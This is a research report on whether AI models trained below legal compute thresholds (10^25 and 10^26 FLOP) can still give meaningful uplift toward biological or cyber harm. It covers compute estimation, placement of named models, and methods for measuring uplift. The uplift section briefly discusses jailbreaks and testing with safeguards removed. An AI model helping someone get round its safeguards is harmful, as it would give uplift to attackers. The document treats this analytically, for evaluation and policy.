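# Can AI Models Below the Compute Thresholds Already Help Cause Serious Harm?

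## What compute thresholds are and why they were adopted

A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which the law subjects an artificial intelligence (AI) model to oversight. The United States government adopted one in October 2023, the European Union in 2024, and California, through state law, in 2025. These rules concern general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots and coding agents. Lawmakers wanted to oversee the few models that might contribute to large-scale harm, for example by helping someone carry out a biological attack or break into critical computer systems, without burdening other developers.

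The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of these steps used to make a model, whereas FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, illustrate the difference with the Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. One A100 running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At that rate, a developer would need roughly 530,000 chip-weeks, or about 10,000 chips running for a year, to reach 10^26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). In practice the developer would need more, because chips rarely run at full speed for long.

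Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict what comes next in a huge body of text or other data, while the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Post-training covers everything the developer does to the model after that. It includes fine-tuning, further training on a smaller and more selective dataset, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software reinforces whatever led to success. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and harmless assistants.

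Using a finished model also takes computation, called inference compute. It grows when a model reasons at length before answering or makes many attempts at the same problem. The American and European definitions discussed below count only the compute used in training.

### The lines in law

| Measure | Date | Line | Legal effect | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | More than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Developers had to notify the government, report how they protected the model and share safety test results | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
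| EU AI Act | August 2024 | More than 10^25 FLOP | The law presumes "systemic risk"; the provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks and report serious incidents | In force; the Commission can amend the figure |
| California SB 1047 | September 2024 | More than 10^26 operations, plus a cost test | Would have placed safety duties on developers of "covered models" | Governor Newsom vetoed it |
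| California SB 53 | September 2025 | More than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Developers must publish transparency reports; those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework | In force; a state review of the definition is due by 1 January 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois frontier AI law | Both enacted by October 2026 | Frameworks similar to SB 53 | Transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting | Enacted |

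Executive Order 14110 was mainly a reporting rule. A company above the line had to tell the government about its training plans, the security of its model weights (the parameters a thief would need to run the model), and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. The line for specialised biological models was lower, at 10^23, because they generally need about a hundredth of the computation that a general-purpose model needs. Heim and Koessler doubted whether a compute line suited such tools, since their performance depends much more on data quality and many laboratories could afford to cross the line. Neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act has a separate figure for biology.

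California's first attempt, SB 1047, combined the compute figure with a cost test. It covered some fine-tuned versions of large models if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, and it let a state agency reset the compute figures later (ETO AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*). Newsom vetoed it and then signed a narrower law, SB 53 (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The think tank report *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) lists New York and Illinois as the other two states with frontier AI laws, and Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 inspired both.

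SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (a broadly capable model that developers can adapt to many uses) trained with more than 10^26 operations. The definition, on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, counts operations from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A company becomes a "frontier developer" once it starts training such a model. According to a California Assembly analysis of the bill, developers who meet only the compute test must publish a high-level transparency report, while those who also have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. The analysis describes these as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

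Revenue therefore determines how much a company must do, but not whether a model counts as a frontier model, which depends only on compute. According to the National Law Review's summary, a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. So a very large company that is a frontier developer because of one big model can still release smaller models that do not trigger this duty, whatever those models can do.

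The European rule is looser. Its legal test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model that crosses 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have them, but its provider can rebut the presumption with evidence that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data and the number of users. Heim and Koessler still considered the compute threshold the most concrete way for a model to qualify, and so probably the most important in the near term.

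People also disagree about which computation to count. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pretraining. Fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the computation, and apart from one small robotics model, the largest share they knew of was about 14%. Developers also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so recounting each time would add work for little benefit. California and the EU both chose a broader count that includes fine-tuning, and the preamble to the EU Act also includes the computation used to generate synthetic training data. On 2024 figures the choice made little difference, but it matters more for developers that use a lot of computation for reinforcement learning.

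### The case for counting compute

Heim and Koessler's case for regulating AI models by training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train them, starts from scaling laws. Researchers trained many models of different sizes and found that as training compute rises, a model's loss, which measures its prediction error, falls fairly regularly. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on practical tasks. A more capable model can do more damage if misused, and because more people will use it and rely on it, its failures can do more damage too. Training compute is therefore a rough early indicator of how much a regulator should worry about a model.

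A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, from the model's planned design and the amount of data. Large training runs cost millions of dollars and companies budget for them carefully, so the estimate usually exists already. Other indicators, such as performance on a test of hacking skill, are more closely tied to the danger, but such a test can't be run until there is a model to test. A developer who knows in advance that a run will exceed the threshold can tighten security before there are any valuable weights to steal.

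A compute threshold is also harder to game than one based on a test score. A company might be able to lower its model's test score while leaving the model nearly as capable. If it trains with less computation and changes nothing else, it gets a weaker model, which is roughly what the regulator would have wanted. Better training methods can make a model as capable with less computation, as Heim and Koessler acknowledged, though they expected this change to be gradual. Outsiders can also check the compute figure. The cloud company that rents out the chips can see how heavily a customer uses them without seeing the model's design or training data.

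Compute thresholds also limit who has to comply. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for a 10^26 run cost about $70 million and those for a 10^25 run about $7 million, assuming a low rental price and excluding staff and earlier experiments. Few universities or start-ups spend that much on one model, so a high threshold excludes most of them without a special exemption. This advantage shrinks as chips improve, because smaller organisations can then afford enough computation to reach a fixed threshold. The computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips had been doubling about every 2.1 years.

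Some of this reasoning reappears in SB 53, which requires the Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the department must consider whether developers can determine before training if the law will apply to them, and whether others can verify the answer. Both considerations concern legal certainty, and a definition can satisfy them while still covering the wrong models.

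Heim and Koessler called training compute a very crude proxy for risk, because it is tied to risk only through a chain of imperfect correlations. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. The last correlation is probably the weakest, since the risk from a model also depends on how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

They proposed using compute thresholds as a first filter. A model that crosses the line should trigger notification duties, evaluations and a risk assessment, plus a few precautions that the developer can drop if they prove unnecessary. The evaluation results should then determine which safeguards the developer has to adopt. For that step they favoured capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become mandatory. In general, they wanted crude measures to trigger light, provisional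 duties, with heavier duties reserved for better measures. Regulators in other fields already work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant's concentration passes a set level before it carries out a full ecological risk assessment, and the EU requires online platforms to assess their systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the Union.

A compute threshold scheme handles harmless models above the threshold much better than dangerous models below it. If a harmless model is above the threshold, the developer loses some time and money, but evaluations show that the model poses little risk and the extra duties can end. If a dangerous model is below it, the law doesn't require the evaluation that would reveal the danger, although many developers test their models voluntarily. The scheme therefore depends on a threshold low enough that dangerous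 models rarely fall below it.

### Whether the line is in the right place

The two best-known thresholds came from different ideas about which models to include. In mid-2024, Heim and Koessler placed the frontier, meaning the most advanced models of the day, at between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. The European threshold of 10^25 covered models already at the frontier. One developer had officially reported a model above it, and outside estimates put several others there, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. The American threshold of 10^26 was set above the frontier to give the government notice of the next generation of models. No developer had officially reported a model above it by July 2024.

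They argued that a regulator who sets the threshold at 10^26 should do so because it believes that no existing model has worrying capabilities, even after post-training. They also suggested that regulators might set the threshold about ten times lower as a margin, since better post-training could later get more capability from the same amount of pretraining. A US threshold with that margin would have been close to the European one.

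The training compute of notable models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010, a pace at which a tenfold increase takes around 20 months. For a while, then, it was reasonable to expect that the most capable models would soon cross 10^26 FLOPs. Outside analysts think some later models have crossed it. But in December 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

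If some of the strongest models in the world fall below the American threshold, it matters a great deal what they can help people do. This help is usually called uplift, meaning how much better people perform a task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have, such as an internet search. A missed model is one that falls below a threshold but gives meaningful uplift towards serious harm. Showing that one exists requires establishing both its training compute, which developers usually keep secret, and its effect on what an attacker can achieve. Whether a model counts as missed also depends on which law is applied. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP is outside California's definition of a frontier model, but EU law presumes that it poses a systemic risk.

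## Working out which models fall below a threshold

Most large developers keep their training compute secret, but outsiders can often estimate it. If a developer has published a model's size and the amount of training data, the estimate takes one line:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the words and word fragments that make up the training text.

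### Where the 6 comes from

The rule goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which counted the operations a language model needs for each token. The forward pass, in which the model predicts the next token, takes about 2N operations because each of the N parameters is used in one multiplication and one addition. The training software then works backwards through the model to find out how to adjust the parameters. *CWM* (2025), a technical report on a coding model, explains that this backward pass takes about twice as many operations because the software has to work out how the error depends on both the parameters and the inputs to each layer. That adds 4N, for a total of 6N per token.

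The rule leaves out some of the computation in attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the ones before it. The omitted computation grows with the length of the text, but it stays relatively small as long as the model's width (how many numbers represent each token) is more than about a twelfth of the text length in tokens. For passages of 8,000 tokens, a width of about 700 is enough, and large models are many times wider.

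Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is an easy case. Meta's Llama Team reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that the model has 405 billion parameters and that pretraining used 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta gives the same total, which is almost four times the European threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the American threshold of 10^26.

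Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, meaning that every parameter is used for every token. A mixture-of-experts model works differently. Many of its layers contain a large number of small sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The other experts do no arithmetic for that token, so N should include only the active parameters. According to DeepSeek-AI, the Chinese developer behind the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and pretraining used 14.8 trillion tokens:

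6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Using all 671 billion parameters by mistake would give 6 × 10^25, which is 18 times too high and above the European threshold. A model's total size is therefore a poor guide to how much computation its training took. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies the same rule to Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and gets 1.3 × 10^24. Llama 3.1 405B is almost the same size but took nearly 30 times as much computation.

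### Estimating from chips or test scores

When a developer doesn't publish N and D, an outsider can estimate training compute from the number of chips, their top speed, how long they ran and what share of the top speed they reached. DeepSeek-V3 can be used to check one method against the other. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours of pretraining on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. To perform 3.3 × 10^24 operations in that time, each chip had to average about 3.4 × 10^14 per second. The essay *Slowdown After 2028* puts the H100's top speed at about 10^15 per second with ordinary 16-bit numbers, so the reported chip-hours were enough, with the chips running at about a third of their top speed.

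The same essay estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 24,000 older A100 chips, using roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The research organisation Epoch AI, which keeps a database of AI models, estimates 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP from the training hardware and the length of the run.

Epoch also estimates compute from test scores when it lacks better information. For each test, it fits a curve relating compute to score using models whose compute is known, then finds the compute on that curve that matches the score of the model in question. It takes the median across all the tests as its estimate. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, while the true figure is about 1.0 × 10^24.

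This method is least reliable for developers that train unusually efficiently, which is where a regulator most needs it. It assumes that a model with high scores used a lot of computation, so it overestimates how much these developers used. Epoch tried to reduce the problem by comparing only with fairly efficient models. It doesn't use the method for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

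### What goes into the count

The 6ND rule estimates the compute used in a single pretraining run. The laws count more than that, and what they include can determine whether a model is above or below a threshold.

Post-training used to add little to a model's total training compute. For DeepSeek-V3, it took about 5,000 of 2.788 million chip-hours, or 0.2%. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), that began to change around September 2024, when developers found ways to use much more reinforcement learning effectively. By one estimate that Epoch cites, they could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months, though probably not for much more than a year.

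Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. California's SB 53 counts both, so the model is above the 10^26 threshold, but it would be below if only pretraining counted. Outsiders will find the reinforcement learning compute hard to estimate because they need to know how much text the model generated during that training, which developers seldom publish.

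Developers can also continue pretraining an older model and release the result under a new name. SB 53 counts the computation from both the original training run and later modifications. Counting only the latest training could give a much smaller total.

Published loss figures give some hints about which models share a pretraining run. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, gives a pretraining loss of 0.279 for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, and 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5. The equal losses suggest, but don't prove, that Anthropic built the models within each group on the same pretrained model. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute on the forum LessWrong, thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI both probably continue pretraining existing models. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), he guesses that Fable 5.2 is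 Fable 5 with more training, not a model trained from scratch.

The EU counts the computation used to generate synthetic data, meaning training text that another model has written, while SB 53's definition doesn't mention it. Generating text requires only the forward pass, which takes about 2N FLOP per token for a model with N parameters. Generating a trillion tokens with Llama 3.1 405B would therefore take about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the European threshold.

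Training the model that writes the data takes far more compute. Meta used the 405B model to improve its smaller Llama models during post-training. Pretraining the 8-billion-parameter version took only about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, but counting the 405B model's training would put its total well above 10^25. The same would be true of almost any small model that had learned from a very large one. Epoch raised the question of whether to count the larger model's training but did not answer it.

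The number format used in training also affects how quickly a model reaches a threshold. Many developers now do part of their training with 8-bit numbers (FP8) instead of 16-bit ones (BF16). FP8 numbers are less precise, but an H100 can process about twice as many per second. Neither California nor the EU distinguishes between the formats, so a developer using FP8 can reach 10^26 operations in about half the chip time. Nesov estimates that FP8 is 4.4 times as fast as BF16 on Nvidia's newer Rubin chips.

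The number format a developer uses affects an estimate based on chips and time, but not the 6ND estimate. An outsider who wrongly assumes that a model trained on H100s used FP8 will get a chip-and-time estimate about twice as high as it should be.

All the estimates here also leave out experiments and abandoned runs. DeepSeek excluded its earlier research from the training cost it published, and Epoch's comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4.5 covers only the final training run of each model.

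### Estimates for the leading models

Epoch's list of large models runs to about mid-2025. It contains 33 models that Epoch believes used at least 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch names another 22 that it thinks used less but can't rule out. Only two models on the list, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26), have central estimates above 10^26. Epoch considers the Grok-3 figure fairly precise because xAI and Elon Musk had said a good deal about the chips and the training time. It labels the Claude Opus 4 figure speculative and gives a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, which includes the American threshold.

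Epoch estimates that Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra was trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. It gives no figure for the later Gemini 2.5 Pro, but thinks that model took more than 10^25 FLOP, given its likely starting point and Google's computing resources.

Several Chinese models are above the European threshold and well below the American one, including ByteDance's Doubao-pro (2.5 × 10^25 FLOP) and Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus (3.6 × 10^25). Some strong models are below both. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has proposed an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, gives two examples in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, used about 4 × 10^24, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B used about 5 × 10^24. Anyone can download and run either model.

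OpenAI's larger models are harder to place. Epoch's list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 operations, with low precision. *Slowdown After 2028* suggests about 3 × 10^26, assuming that OpenAI used around 100,000 H100 chips. Epoch's later article uses an illustrative cost of around $200 million for pretraining GPT-4.5, which would buy nearly 3 × 10^26 operations at Heim and Koessler's price of roughly $70 million for 10^26. These estimates are all rough, and they fall on both sides of the American threshold.

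GPT-5 came after GPT-4.5 and was better at many tasks, but Epoch thinks it very likely used less training compute. OpenAI had focused on post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 is below 10^26 if Epoch's lower figure for GPT-4.5 is right, but could be on either side if the higher figure is right. Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected that 10 notable models would be above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, and more than 200 by 2030. Anthropic's disclosure makes it less safe to assume that those 10 will include the most capable models of 2026.

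### What Anthropic disclosed

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish wrote on X that most of the year's Claude models were below 10^26 FLOP, including some that had advanced the frontier. He added that many had used far less, and that people tend to overestimate how much computation Anthropic uses for training. He credited much of the recent gain in capabilities to better algorithms.

According to IT之家, he added that Anthropic can't see other developers' figures but believes it trains more efficiently than they do. If so, OpenAI's and Google's models may not be as far below the threshold. He also said that publishing the information would hurt Anthropic competitively, but that the issue had become too important to keep it secret.

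Kaplan went further the same day, saying, according to 机器之心, that a developer might in future be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10^26. The developer would still need a lot of computation for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

McCandlish did not name the models. He said "most", and Anthropic's releases that year included smaller models such as Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, so the largest could be above the threshold even if most were below it. His statement also covers only released models. Anthropic's charts show three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and the November model is the strongest the company uses internally.

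It is also unclear what he counted. The LessWrong user backslashN says a follow-up post confirmed that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning. That would rule out the simplest way the figure could be misleading, which is by omitting those stages. It doesn't settle whether the computation used to train an older model counts toward a model built on it, or whether the computation used to generate synthetic data counts.

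Nesov reads the statement narrowly. He thinks it is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26, and probably Claude Opus 5.5 as well. Some earlier Opus models would then fall below the threshold, probably versions 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly 5.0.

The disclosure also led him to cut his estimate for the Opus 4 models to about a quarter of what it had been. He had assumed about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter, which comes to about 3 × 10^26 by the 6ND rule. He now guesses 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, or about 7 × 10^25. An outsider couldn't have checked either change, but together they moved the models from well above the American threshold to below it.

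The public guesses for Mythos have a similar weakness. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, quotes the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's speculation that Anthropic used around 10^27 FLOP, based on the company's total computing power. A comment on the essay *My picture of the present in AI* reaches a similar figure, 1.3 × 10^27, by assuming that Anthropic had the equivalent of 200,000 H100 chips running in FP8 at 40% of top speed for three months.

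That calculation shows how much compute Anthropic could have used, and the company may have used much less. Even if the guess for Mythos is four times too high, as Nesov's was for Opus 4, the model would still be above 10^26. Mythos and Fable seem more likely than not to be above the American threshold, but nobody outside Anthropic can confirm it.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, gave a similar figure on 30 November 2026 while arguing against a threshold of 10^25. He put leading frontier models at roughly 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). That could be right for the very largest models, but as a description of leading models in general it is hard to reconcile with McCandlish's statement four days later, since some of the models that had advanced the frontier used less than a tenth as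 much.

The table places some of the models discussed here relative to the thresholds, using the best available figures. "Probably" means that the placement is based mainly on the developer's resources or on comparison with other models.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Source of the figure | 10^25 | 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6ND, from DeepSeek's report | Below | Below |
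| DeepSeek-R1 | About 4 × 10^24 | MIRI | Below | Below |
| gpt-oss-120B | About 5 × 10^24 | MIRI | Below | Below |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, from hardware | Above | Below |
| Doubao-pro | 2.5 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, from size and data | Above | Below |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Meta, and 6ND | Above | Below |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No figure | Epoch AI | Probably above | Unknown |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 or about 3 × 10^26 | Epoch AI; *Slowdown After 2028* | Above | Unknown |
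| GPT-5 | Less than GPT-4.5 | Epoch AI | Unknown | Unknown |
| Claude Opus 4 | 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 | Epoch AI, speculative | Above | Unknown |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Epoch AI, from hardware and xAI's statements | Above | Above |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | Less than 10^26 | McCandlish | Unknown | Below |
| Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5 | Perhaps 10^27 for Mythos | Outside guesses | Probably above | Unknown, probably above |
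| GPT-6.2 Astra | No figure | None | Unknown | Unknown |

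## Deciding what counts as meaningful uplift

We can't tell whether a model's uplift is meaningful just from knowing that it falls below a compute threshold. People who say a model is good enough to help with an attack can mean quite different things.

People who say a model provides meaningful uplift may mean that it can plan and carry out every step of a task once someone gives it a goal. They may also mean that it lets an unskilled person do something that used to take years of training, or that it helps a skilled person work faster or succeed more often. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another. For example, a model that explains textbook material well might help a beginner but be no use to a chemist, who might save weeks with a different model whose advice the beginner couldn't follow.

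OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, links help for novices to more frequent attacks using known biological or chemical agents, and links help for experts to new agents that could kill millions.

Studies of biological weapons mostly look at what people know or do with a model's help, so they provide evidence about how much models help novices and skilled people. They show little about whether a model could do the whole task itself, which would require it to control laboratory equipment. A cyberattack can take place entirely on computers, so testers can give a model a practice network and see how far it gets alone. This directly tests whether the model can carry out a whole attack, but it doesn't measure how much it would help a human hacker.

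### Compared with what?

Suppose that 10% of people complete a task using only internet search, 18% with last year's model and 20% with a new one. The new model doubles the success rate of internet search but improves on the older model's rate by only a ninth. If people who can ask an expert colleague succeed 40% of the time, the new model is a poor substitute for the colleague. All three comparisons are legitimate. Comparing the new model with internet search shows how much AI has added in total, while comparing it with the older model shows how much the latest release has added.

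Developers have chosen different baselines. OpenAI's threshold for help to novices uses a baseline of unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which applies to Google DeepMind's models, uses a baseline without generative AI. For new kinds of weapon, the baseline in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a hypothetical world whose best AI models are those of 2023.

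A fixed baseline makes gradual change visible. If each of five successive models raises the success rate by 15% over the one before, no single release looks alarming, but together they double it.

Google also considers marginal risk, meaning the risk that a release adds to what is already available. If another company's public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, Google reasons that its own release is less likely to add much risk. This reasoning is sensible for a single release, but every developer can use it. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so a capable one below the compute thresholds could lower the marginal risk of every similar model that follows.

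*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes a stricter test of whether a model could "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Read literally, this test would exclude a model that raised an attacker's chance of success from 3% to 8%, because the attacker might have succeeded anyway, even though attacks would succeed more than twice as often.

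The choice of participants matters as well. OpenAI's "novice" has a basic relevant technical background, and Anthropic gives the example of someone with an undergraduate science or engineering degree. A trial that recruits members of the public tests a less skilled group. Google defines its group by resources instead of skill, as "low to medium resourced actors".

The length of a trial also affects how much uplift it measures. If a model finds in an hour what a person would find in a week, it will look very useful in a one-day trial and much less so in a three-month one. But people may need weeks to learn to use a model well, and a short trial would miss the help they get after that.

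Finally, researchers have to decide whether to leave the safeguards on. Testing with them on shows what users can get from the released product, while testing with them off shows what the model can do if someone steals the weights or finds a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the safeguards). The test with safeguards off is more relevant for an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-R1, since anyone with the weights may be able to remove the safeguards.

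Even then, testers may get less out of a model than a determined attacker would. Google warns that others may put much more effort into drawing out a capability than its own assessors do. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its policy's version history that some of its evaluations before October 2024 lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step.

### From test questions to real attacks

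Test results are the easiest evidence to gather. Evaluators might ask a model several hundred questions about virology or software flaws and compare its score with that of experts. A high score shows that the model has the knowledge, but not that a person could use it or that a lack of knowledge had been holding attackers back. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found that the experts surveyed generally saw the limits of model evaluations as an obstacle to setting and checking capability thresholds.

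Written plans are a step closer to an attack. Researchers ask some people to plan an attack with a model and others to plan one without it, and specialists grade the plans. The group without the model provides a baseline for measuring how much the model helps people. But a plan that looks good on paper can still fail at a step that requires hands-on skill or the ability to recognise what has gone wrong.

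Supervised practical work tests whether people can carry out the steps of an attack. Participants might attempt harmless laboratory tasks that use some of the same techniques, or break into a practice network. But the researchers usually provide the equipment and materials, participants don't have to avoid the police, and a practice network may have no defenders watching it. Success shows that people can do those steps under those conditions, but not whether they could complete the rest of an attack.

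Real incidents remove the doubt about realism, but they have no comparison group. Investigators can establish that an attacker used a model and what the attacker achieved, but they can't rerun the attack without the model. They also see only the attacks that someone noticed, and the fullest account may come from the company whose model the attacker used. A lack of incidents doesn't prove much if few people have tried to use models for attacks.

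### How small gains add up

An attack often has several steps that must all succeed. Take a task with five independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success:

0.5^5 ≈ 0.031, or about 3%

Now suppose that a model raises the chance at each step to 60%:

0.6^5 ≈ 0.078, or about 8%

The model makes success at each of the five steps 1.2 times as likely, so the whole task succeeds about 2.5 times as often (1.2^5 ≈ 2.5). A researcher who tested only one step would see a modest benefit.

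Because the probabilities multiply, one hard step can also keep the whole task unlikely to succeed. If the model raises the chance of success on four steps to 60% but the fifth stays at 1%, the whole task succeeds about 0.13% of the time. Even perfect help with those four steps could not raise that above 1%. A model that helped only with the hardest step, raising its chance of success from 1% to 50%, would make the whole task 50 times as likely to succeed. In its advice on cyber risk, the Frontier Model Forum accordingly tells companies to look for the bottlenecks in an attack where AI could make a real difference.

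If extra time lets the attacker try each step twice, the chance of passing a step is 75% without the model and 84% with it. The whole task then succeeds about 24% of the time without the model and 42% with it. The ratio between the two success rates has fallen from 2.5 to 1.8, but the difference has grown from about 5 percentage points to 18. Extra time would therefore make the model seem less important in a study that reports ratios and more important in one that reports differences. The number of successful attacks the model adds depends on the difference. If ten groups a year attempted the task, the model would add about half a success a year in the original case and nearly two with the second tries.

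The steps are unlikely to be independent, because someone who is good at one is often good at the others. In the extreme case, where the same people pass every step, the model would raise overall success only from 50% to 60%. The 2.5-fold figure shows how gains can compound, but it is not an estimate for any real attack.

### Why a small trial can miss a doubling

Suppose researchers give the whole task to 100 people with a model and 100 without, and three people succeed in each group. The model could still have made a large difference. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates, roughly the range of true values compatible with the result, runs from about 0.2 to 4.8, so the model could have cut the success rate by about four-fifths or increased it almost fivefold.

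If eight people with the model had succeeded, as we would expect from the five-step example, the interval would run from about 0.7 to 9.8. That still includes 1, the value that indicates no effect.

The trouble is the number of successes. With *a* successes in one group, *b* in the other and *n* people in each, the usual approximation for the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is:

√(1/a + 1/b − 2/n)

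When *a* and *b* are both 3, the first two terms make up nearly all of the uncertainty, and recruiting more people helps mainly by producing more successes. The approximation is rough for such small numbers, but more exact methods also give very wide intervals.

If the two groups do equally well, researchers need about 16 successes in each to rule out a doubling of the success rate. At a 3% success rate, that takes about 500 people per group. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling when the model has no effect, they would need about 1,000 per group. A laboratory trial of that size would be very expensive, and a finding of "no significant difference" from a much smaller one should not be very reassuring.

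Researchers can learn more by scoring every step. If they give each participant a working result from the previous step, everyone can attempt all five steps, so 100 people make 500 attempts. If the attempts are roughly independent, a rise from 250 successes to 300 would be clear evidence of a benefit. Researchers would still have to calculate the effect on the whole task, and the result would depend on how the steps are related.

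### The developers' capability thresholds

The three developers' current definitions use the ideas above but include few numbers. OpenAI uses the term "zero-day", which means a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

| Developer and level | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain, and use, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | No separate threshold |
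| Anthropic, novel weapons | Can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to developing new weapons with catastrophic potential | No separate threshold |
| OpenAI, High | Gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats | Removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, including by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
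| OpenAI, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, with tools and equipment, completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle for a regulated or new biological threat "without human intervention" | Finds zero-days of all severity levels and builds working exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or devises and carries out new attack strategies from a high-level goal |
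| Google, tracked level | Gives low to medium resourced actors uplift that creates a material risk of attacks causing "significant but not severe harm" | No tracked level |
| Google, critical level | Gives low to medium resourced actors uplift that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" for additional expected harm at severe scale |

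Google's biological and chemical levels also cover radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025. Constantin (August 2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework, but OpenAI still applied its Critical level to a new model in September.

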